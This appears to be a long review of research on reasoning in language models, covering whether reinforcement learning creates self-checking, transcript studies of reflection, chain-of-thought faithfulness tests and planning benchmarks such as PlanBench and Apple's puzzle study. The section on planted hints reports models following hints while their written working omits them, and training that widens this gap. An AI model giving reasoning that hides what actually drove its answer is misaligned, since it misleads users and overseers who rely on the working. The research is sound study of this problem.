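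The title also implies that later training contributes a good deal, since someone who knows how to check a calculation but not when to do it will miss many errors. The hybrid used the reasoning model at every token, so the base model never had to decide when to check a step or change its approach.

### Whether later training draws out an ability or creates one

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues give further evidence that the base model can already do most of the reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, then had the original base model solve 120 AIME problems with varying amounts of help from the trained version.

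| Who chose the tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's top choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Starting the base model's answers with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, recovered about a third of the gain. This opening seems to have led the base model to work more productively. Using the trained model's choice of token at about 4% of positions recovered 90% of the gain. Answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so this meant replacing about 250 tokens per answer, more than the "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle might suggest. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not give the same benefit, so the choice of where to intervene mattered.

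*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often many open models wrote the word "wait" over the course of training. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. In OLMo-3, "wait" became about 100 times as frequent during a late stage of pretraining, when the developers added text from reasoning models. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

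These counts suggest that models usually get the word from their training text. They don't show where checking comes from, because a model can check its work without writing "wait", as Qwen did in Countdown. A model that writes more reflection also doesn't necessarily depend on it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding right answers does not ensure that a model's written reasoning drives its answer.

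Researchers often use another model to count the behaviour, which can make the counts unreliable. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%, but by the labels of one of the two AI judges, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. Gandhi and colleagues also used an AI judge to count the four habits, but their accuracy figures do not depend on it.

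Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's judgement. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the start of a solution, either correct or containing one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

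The model raised more false alarms after training, but its detection of real errors improved much more. The two rates would not have moved so far apart if it had only learned to write "wait" more often. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation mainly to better decisions about when to revise, and much less to better solutions.

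*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues more directly that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, by improving simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions that the base model did not produce. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 16 attempts will usually earn no reward. But it can practise on two-step problems, which it solves a quarter of the time. If that practice raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time, which is for practical purposes a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

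The prompt used to test the base model can also affect how much ability later training appears to create. Kou and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% on MATH problems before reinforcement learning turned it into Open-Reasoner-Zero, but they used a prompt on which the base model does badly. Venhoff and colleagues measured 61.1% for the same base model with a different prompt. Much of the apparent gain from 10.8% may therefore be the model learning to respond to the prompt.

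The evidence on checking best fits a mixture of the two readings, in which pretraining gives models a weak and rarely used ability to notice and repair errors, and reinforcement learning makes them use it more often and at better moments. How much comes from pretraining also depends on when the model was trained. Some recent base models were trained on large amounts of text written by reasoning models, whereas GPT-4 came out before such models existed. OLMo-2's early checkpoints, trained on ordinary web text, are probably a better guide to what GPT-4 could have learned in pretraining, although they are much smaller than GPT-4.

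There is much less evidence about subgoal setting than about checking, and few experiments besides Gandhi and colleagues' measured it separately. They found it in a base model before any reinforcement learning, but training on Countdown tended to reduce it when the model had other strategies to use. Countdown can be solved by trial and error, so it may be a poor task for learning to divide up a problem.

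## Transcript studies of what a model's checks change

Reinforcement learning leads models to check their work more often, but a check improves an answer only if it changes something. Open-weight reasoning models show their full working, so researchers can count how often that happens. They have found that most checks confirm what the model had already written. Some researchers even doubt that the meaning of the written working affects the answer at all.

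### Checks after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 transcripts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They looked for candidate answers, lines that answer the question or leave only a trivial step, such as adding two known numbers. A language model listed these lines without judging them, and a program then marked each one right or wrong. People checked 426 of the candidates and accepted about 94%.

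Reflection here means everything a model writes after its first candidate answer. A reflection is confirmatory if it ends in the same answer as before, whether right or wrong, and corrective if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and usually under 2% were corrective. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

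Those figures make reflection look almost worthless, but they hide large differences between problem sets.

| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, first answer | Qwen3-8B, final answer | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first answer | DeepSeek-R1-0528, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 82.6% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
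| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |

On MATH-500, the easiest set, reflection removed two-thirds of both models' errors. Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per problem, or nearly 3,000 reflections over the 500 problems. For a gain of 5.2 points, reflection only has to correct 26 more answers than it makes wrong, which is less than 1% of those reflections. When most first answers are right, most checks will confirm them, even if checking is very useful.

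Some of the gain on MATH-500 may not be real, because the language model sometimes mislabeled a line as an answer. As a more direct test, Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.0 points. This was less than the transcripts suggested, but still more than half of all the errors, counting both those that reflection would have fixed and those it would have left uncorrected. Across all five sets, accuracy fell by 3.8 points and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens.

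Reflections can also help as training text. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on transcripts cut off at different candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on transcripts cut at the sixth candidate scored about 4 points higher than those trained on ones cut at the first. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Including more corrective reflections in the training text made no clear difference, even to how often the models corrected themselves.

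### Corrections on the way to an answer

Kang and colleagues' method misses any mistake that a model fixes before reaching its first candidate answer, which on a long problem could be most of its mistakes.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced how each step in 1,260 transcripts depended on earlier ones. The transcripts came from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones, and covered competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. The reasoning models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per transcript and final answers about 6 times. In one chemistry problem, a model calculated the mass of a group of atoms as 16 + 13, then recalculated it as 16 + 29 = 45 and used the new figure.

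When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. The new version was also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). These local corrections helped on the whole, although most of the steps that the models "corrected" were already right. The figures are approximate because language models did most of the labelling and judged the steps, and they were only moderately accurate at identifying links between steps.

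Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured how often such checks are needed. They had GPT-5 label the steps in transcripts from four reasoning models. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total. They divided these into rethinks, which change the approach to the problem, and rechecks, which go over an existing result. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed the result. Like Kang and colleagues, they found more reflection on easier problems, where there is less to correct.

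If 5% to 15% of rechecks find an error, a transcript with 19 rechecks would contain about one to three corrections. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies that used different models and definitions. Even one uncorrected error can ruin an answer, so a check that usually finds no error is wasteful only if the model could have predicted that result.

Long and colleagues found that whether a recheck is necessary is often predictable. They collected past rechecks and labelled each as necessary or unnecessary. When a model began a new recheck, their scaffold looked up similar cases and, if most had been unnecessary, inserted a short note telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cut token use by 8%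 to 19% with a simpler rule, which blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability.

The timing of reflection also differs between right and wrong transcripts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at AIME problems in *The Shape of Overthinking*. They found that early, isolated repairs were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong transcripts more often had clusters of serious backtracking near the end. A model that is stuck on a hard problem is likely both to backtrack late and to fail, so this pattern doesn't show that late backtracking causes failure.

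### Training on irrelevant working

All of these counts rest on the assumption that the text records how the model reached its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the text has to make sense to help. They trained small networks (about 380 million parameters, with no pretraining) to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

The training text included records of searches by A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each square, A\* adds the number of steps taken so far, g, to an estimate of the number remaining, h. It then explores the square with the lowest total. The estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls, so from square (1,3) to a goal at (2,5) it is 1 + 2 = 3. The records list every square that A\* considers or explores, with its g and h. A program can check every line of these records, which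 is not possible with a chain of thought in English.

One group of networks learned from mazes with the correct working and path. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but with the working from a different maze. A third learned from paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, using working written in English.

| Network | Mazes in training | Mazes in test | Paths only | Correct working | Swapped working |
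|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Branching corridors | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small | Branching corridors | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small | Scattered walls | Same kind | Not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Small | Scattered walls | Caves | Not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Branching corridors | Same kind | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Branching corridors | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
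| Qwen3-8B | Branching corridors | Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The small networks trained on irrelevant working did about as well as those trained on correct working, and sometimes much better. They produced working for the wrong maze and then a correct path through the right one. Both groups did far better than the networks trained on paths alone, so writing something first helped even when its content could not have helped. Networks trained on a mix of correct and irrelevant working scored lower than those trained on only one kind, which led the researchers to suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

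Even the networks trained on correct working sometimes gave a correct path after invalid working. For the scattered-wall network, 81% of correct paths came after valid working. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised its score on the same kind of maze from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with valid working fell to 43%.

### The dispute over reading the working as thought

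Many of the same researchers, at Arizona State University, drew a general conclusion in a position paper. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that people should not treat a model's working as a window into how it reached its answer. They give several reasons besides the maze results:

- Models learned their style from human writing, so working that contains "hmm" or "aha" may imitate human problem solving without serving the same purpose.
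- Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing requires the working to be valid.
- Long working doesn't necessarily mean a hard problem. A network trained on mazes often wrote extremely long working for an empty grid, and solved only 5 of 100 such grids.
- In an experiment with people who could not check the answers themselves, showing the working made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

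The researchers argue that any meaning in the working may be accidental, so users should rely on an independent check of the answer. They do not rule out meaningful working, or object to studying how the text helps the model. They suggest that the text may act as an addition to the prompt that makes a good answer more likely, whether or not people can understand it.

Small networks trained only on mazes may not be representative of large language models. A pretrained model is trained on a great deal of text in which the steps lead to the conclusion, so it may have learned to use them. The Qwen3-8B results support this objection more than the paper acknowledges. The paper presents them as largely consistent with its other findings because training on swapped working still raised accuracy far above that of the untrained base model. But training on paths alone did too, and it beat swapped working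 on four of the five kinds of maze. Correct working beat swapped working on all five, by more than 20 points on long corridors. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen may have seen similar mazes in pretraining.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that pretrained Llama and Qwen models, when trained to answer questions that could be split into checkable parts, did better with incorrect working than with correct working. So the effect occurs in larger networks as well as tiny ones, though not in every test of the larger ones.

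Their argument about "aha" is weaker. They say a model has no internal state that could change at such a moment, and that the only difference at the next step is one more token in the input. But steering experiments by Ward and colleagues found a signal in a network's activity several tokens before it began to backtrack. Such words can therefore reflect something in the network, though this does not make "aha" a sign of sudden insight.

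The maze experiment shows that a network can learn to do well with meaningless working, but the dispute is about whether a model ignores working that is meaningful. To test that, researchers have to change the working and see whether the answer changes too.

### Cutting and editing a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in 2023, using versions of Anthropic's Claude. They cut the chain of thought short, reworded it or added a mistake. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they found the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more recent version, which replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis or adds a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the chain. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what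 actually produced the answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut transcripts from three open-weight reasoning models after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only transcripts in which the reasoning had improved the answer. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and the answer then stayed the same. On average, one of Google's Gemma 4 models reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the problem set, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

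They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on AIME problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged after edits before the boundary | Answer unchanged after edits beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The answer clearly depended on the content of the earlier working. Before the boundary, the model also sometimes settled on one answer with high confidence and later replaced it, so some of its reconsideration was real. Beyond the boundary, it often questioned and rechecked its answer with little effect. But the edits to the earlier part were more severe, because the researchers then made the model answer immediately, with no chance to repair the damage. When they edited the later part, the model could still rely on the intact earlier working.

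A newer experiment also found that the content of written reasoning matters. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave each of two checkpoints of a model the reasoning the other had written for 100 arithmetic problems. Both checkpoints could answer almost every problem without written reasoning. Still, replacing the earlier checkpoint's complete reasoning with the later one's raised the earlier checkpoint's accuracy by 7 points and the later one's by 4. The paper concludes that written reasoning has a clear causal effect on the output.

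Editing tests are easy to misread, especially as evidence about checking, because a model's answer stays the same whether the model corrects a planted mistake or ignores the working. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for changing their answers after a planted mistake learned to explore and correct themselves less. Cutting the working has a different problem, because it removes information as well as reasoning. Models rewarded for being sensitive to cuts learned to write shorter, less informative working, so their answers became closer to guesses.

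Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recovered from a planted wrong step, often while writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". However, planted errors or irrelevant text could more than triple the length of the working. Rewording the chain without changing its content removed many expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy. This suggests that the phrases have some function, although the new style may have affected the models in other ways.

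Models recover much less well when more of the reasoning is bad. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started models off with reasoning that was empty of content, about another question, or wrong. The models could usually identify irrelevant reasoning when asked directly, but they often continued it when it appeared as their own. Larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones by a short irrelevant opening. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong reasoning helped a good deal, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch. Unlike the models in von Recum and colleagues' study, these had no correct earlier steps of their own to return to.

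In all these tests, a model might recognise an edit and behave differently because of it, which would make the results less reliable. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect changes, and were no better with their own working than with another model's. This makes the editing tests more credible, and suggests that the models have little ability to recognise their own text.

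### Planted hints

Another kind of test changes the question instead of the working. Researchers add a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether the working mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that it often did not. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the working mentioned such hints 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

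Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Some of the variation between studies may come from the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the full working but only 28.6% of the final replies that users see.

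Training can widen the gap between how often a model follows hints and how often it mentions them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often but still rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training each made it mention hints substantially more often, so reinforcement learning does not have to leave hints unmentioned.

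*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A written account always leaves something out, and the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer. Hint tests are therefore better evidence that the reasoning is incomplete than that it is useless. The omission still matters for self-evaluation. If a model picks B because of the professor and then writes "checking the options, B is correct", a reader will mistake the remark for an independent check.

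### Reading a check in a transcript

Suppose two models both write "yes, that's correct" after every right step, but after a wrong step one would write "no" and the other would still write "yes". On any problem where neither makes a mistake, their transcripts are identical, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting confirmatory reflections.

Transcripts that contain mistakes are more informative. In the mathematics and science transcripts that Lee and colleagues examined, 78.1% of steps were right when the model commented on them favourably, 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it was negative. The comments are therefore some indication of whether a step is right, but more than a fifth of the steps that received favourable comments were wrong.

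A visible correction is the strongest evidence a transcript alone can provide. If a model replaces a wrong value with the right one and uses the new value from then on, it has made a useful correction, whatever happened inside the network. The transcript can't show whether the model needed to write "wait, that's wrong" to make the correction. Testing that would require changing the model's written verdict on a step without changing the step itself. But these experiments mostly changed steps, numbers or whole passages.

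## Planning tests with rules a program can check

In a planning puzzle with fixed rules, a program can carry out a proposed plan one action at a time and report the first action that breaks a rule, so nobody has to judge whether the model's reasoning makes sense. Researchers had long used such puzzles to compare search programs, and in 2022 a group at Arizona State University built a set of them for language models. GPT-4 failed about two-thirds of the simplest ones. By 2026, the best language model in one study solved slightly more hard competition tasks than the best search program, but this result doesn't show whether it solved them by planning.

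### A planning task with three blocks

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) defines a classical planning problem by its initial state, its goal and its domain. The domain lists the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the solver can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The solver knows all the relevant facts from the start and every action has a predictable result, so the solver only has to work out which actions to take and in what order.

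In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) work through a Blocksworld task with three blocks. At the start, B is on C, while A and C are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on C and C on B. The hand can hold one block at a time.

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack B from C | B is on C, nothing is on B, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
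| Put down B | The hand holds B | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up C | C is on the table, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | The hand holds C |
| Stack C on B | The hand holds C, nothing is on B | C is on B |
| Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on C | The hand holds A, nothing is on C | A is on C, and C is on B |

This plan is valid because each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. Even this small task takes a little foresight. After moving B, a solver could immediately put A on C and meet half of the goal, but it would then have to take A off again to move C.

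The language model Qwen-Coder began its plan by unstacking A from C, but A was not on C, so the plan failed at its first action. The rest was nearly right, and would match the plan in the table if A and B were swapped and two needless actions removed. Across all their tests, Armony and colleagues found that on average only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan worked, while the plans a search program produced averaged 8.4 actions.

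### Why researchers disguise the names

Researchers usually write these tasks in a formal language called PDDL, with names such as "stack" and "on-table" for the actions and relations. A language model trained on a lot of text about stacking things might pick a plausible next action from these words without working out where the blocks are. To test for this, researchers replace each name with an unrelated word or random string throughout the task. The renamed task has the same states, actions and solutions, so a search program, which doesn't use the names' meanings, does exactly as well as before.

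Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, disguised 40 Blocksworld tasks by replacing some or all of the names in them. Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, but with names replaced, more of its actions were badly formed or broke the rules. With only 40 tasks, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

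A drop like this suggests that the model relied on what the words mean, but it doesn't suggest that the model can't plan. People would probably also find it harder to stack blocks if the instructions used random strings. A high score on disguised tasks is more informative, although a model may still recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure.

### GPT-4, o1 and the "can't plan" position

The Arizona State group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. Mystery Blocksworld is the disguised version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared earlier models with two early versions of o1, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. The table shows results without a solved example in the prompt.

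| Solver | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a search program | 100% | 100% |

In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning. In their view, ordinary models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", adapting something similar from their training text. That would explain why GPT-4 solved a third of the tasks when they were described in familiar words and almost none when the wording was disguised.

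Another test of GPT-4 supports this explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues added a key to the prompt that translated the disguised names back into the ordinary ones. With the key, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the tasks. If it could plan in ordinary words, the key should have restored most of its score, because GPT-4 is good at translation.

In this position, language models have a supporting role: they propose plans, and an external verifier checks them. One such system solved 82% of a sample of the Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 was not a reliable verifier, because it accepted many of its own wrong plans.

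Valmeekam and colleagues treated o1 as a different kind of system, an approximate reasoner, and called its results a huge improvement. In case o1 had seen Mystery Blocksworld in training, they made a new version with random strings as names, and o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the tasks. On Logistics, another standard planning domain, it solved 94% of the tasks with plain names and 52% with disguised names.

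o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 longer Blocksworld tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. When the researchers changed tasks so that the goal couldn't be reached, it identified the goal as impossible 27% of the time and wrote a full plan 54% of the time. It cost about $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer, at almost no cost.

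### Competition tasks in 2025 and 2026

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They first posted their results in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks.

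Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. Its prompt contained the task in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. A standard checking program, VAL, tested every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three search programs, including two winners from the 2023 competition, for up to 30 minutes per task.

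| Solver | Tasks solved with plain names (of 360) | Tasks solved in disguise (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a search program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best search program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from April 2025, solved 20 tasks, while GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the difference. The results therefore refute the claim that language models can't plan only if "language models" includes reasoning models. They give little reason to think that GPT-4 could plan, since GPT-4.1 solved nothing once the names were removed.

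The table below breaks down the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu. The last column shows whether Gemini identified the domain in its working on the disguised tasks.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini, plain | Gemini, disguised | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (painting a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
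| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to set places) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. Gemini was far ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and far behind in Rovers. Running all three search programs on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

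Gemini recognised four of the domains from their structure alone. In one case, it worked out that a task with meaningless names was about pushing boxes around a grid, and so was Sokoban. It may then have drawn on what it had read about the game. But recognition does not seem to explain its high score in disguise. It lost seven tasks in the four domains it identified and seven in the four it did not. (A model could also recognise a domain without mentioning it in its working.)

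Disguising the tasks made Gemini write out much more reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of about 65,000 tokens. Running out of tokens may therefore explain why it failed some disguised tasks that it solved undisguised.

Several plans had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 for the elevator domain. If errors were independent, a model would need to get each action right 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of writing a plan that long. That is much better execution than that of the models that lost track of a running total within 15 turns.

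Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, even one with unnecessary steps. They did not test optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan, and say that search programs still have a decisive advantage there. Search programs also need far less hardware. They ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes on specialised chips.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

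In June 2025, researchers at Apple had reached a much more negative conclusion. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles and made each one gradually larger. Three were Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and a version of Blocksworld. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

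The main comparison was between reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of DeepSeek's models. The non-reasoning versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds failed every time. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

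Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that much of this collapse came from the design of the tests:

- **Output limits.** Moving n disks in Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need around 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write.
- **Impossible puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test counted these cases as failures.
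- **A harder question than the test checked.** The Blocksworld prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, which is much harder to find than any valid plan, though the checker accepted either.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But most models had failed before reaching nine disks, well within the output limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen suggests that the models cut long answers short before reaching the limit, and one did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". That can't explain most of the failures, though, because the models made illegal moves early on. With eight disks, the first mistake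 typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Writing a program that solves Tower of Hanoi doesn't settle the matter either, because it is a textbook exercise that a model can write from memory. Running code does help in practice, however. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models failed on deep logic circuits without tools but did much better when they could run code.

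One of Apple's own experiments suggests that the models failed at Tower of Hanoi mainly because they had trouble carrying out a plan rather than finding one. When Shojaee and colleagues put the full procedure in the prompt, so that the models didn't need to find a plan, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found the same thing in Checkers Jumping.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for this kind of failure. When a network predicts a token, it draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. They suggest that small errors in attention build up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the combined error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions, q, in which an error can plausibly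 go. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

For example, the table below shows how accuracy changes with length when r = 0.0001. The last row shows accuracy when errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, chosen to give the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that build up | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Independent errors | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

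When errors build up, accuracy stays almost unchanged on short tasks and then falls steeply on longer ones, which can look like a sudden loss of ability. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on a version of Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, shuffled disk labels and a prompt that gave a rule for every move. The results from two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1 followed the predicted curve.

Neither output limits nor a long build-up of errors can explain the failures on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have had little to recall. This result is the paper's best evidence of a weakness in planning.

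Newer models can solve harder problems before they start to fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models on nine tasks of increasing difficulty, including Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro handled the fifth or sixth level on most tasks before its accuracy fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the tasks with many constraints or steps.

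### Choosing one move at a time

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No position takes more than 31 moves to solve. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 random puzzles to solve without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% with a prompt that demonstrated a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than one puzzle at the first attempt.

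Feedback raised GPT-5-Thinking's success rate a good deal, to 68%. The researchers let it resume from the last valid position up to three times and told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest remaining solution had. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

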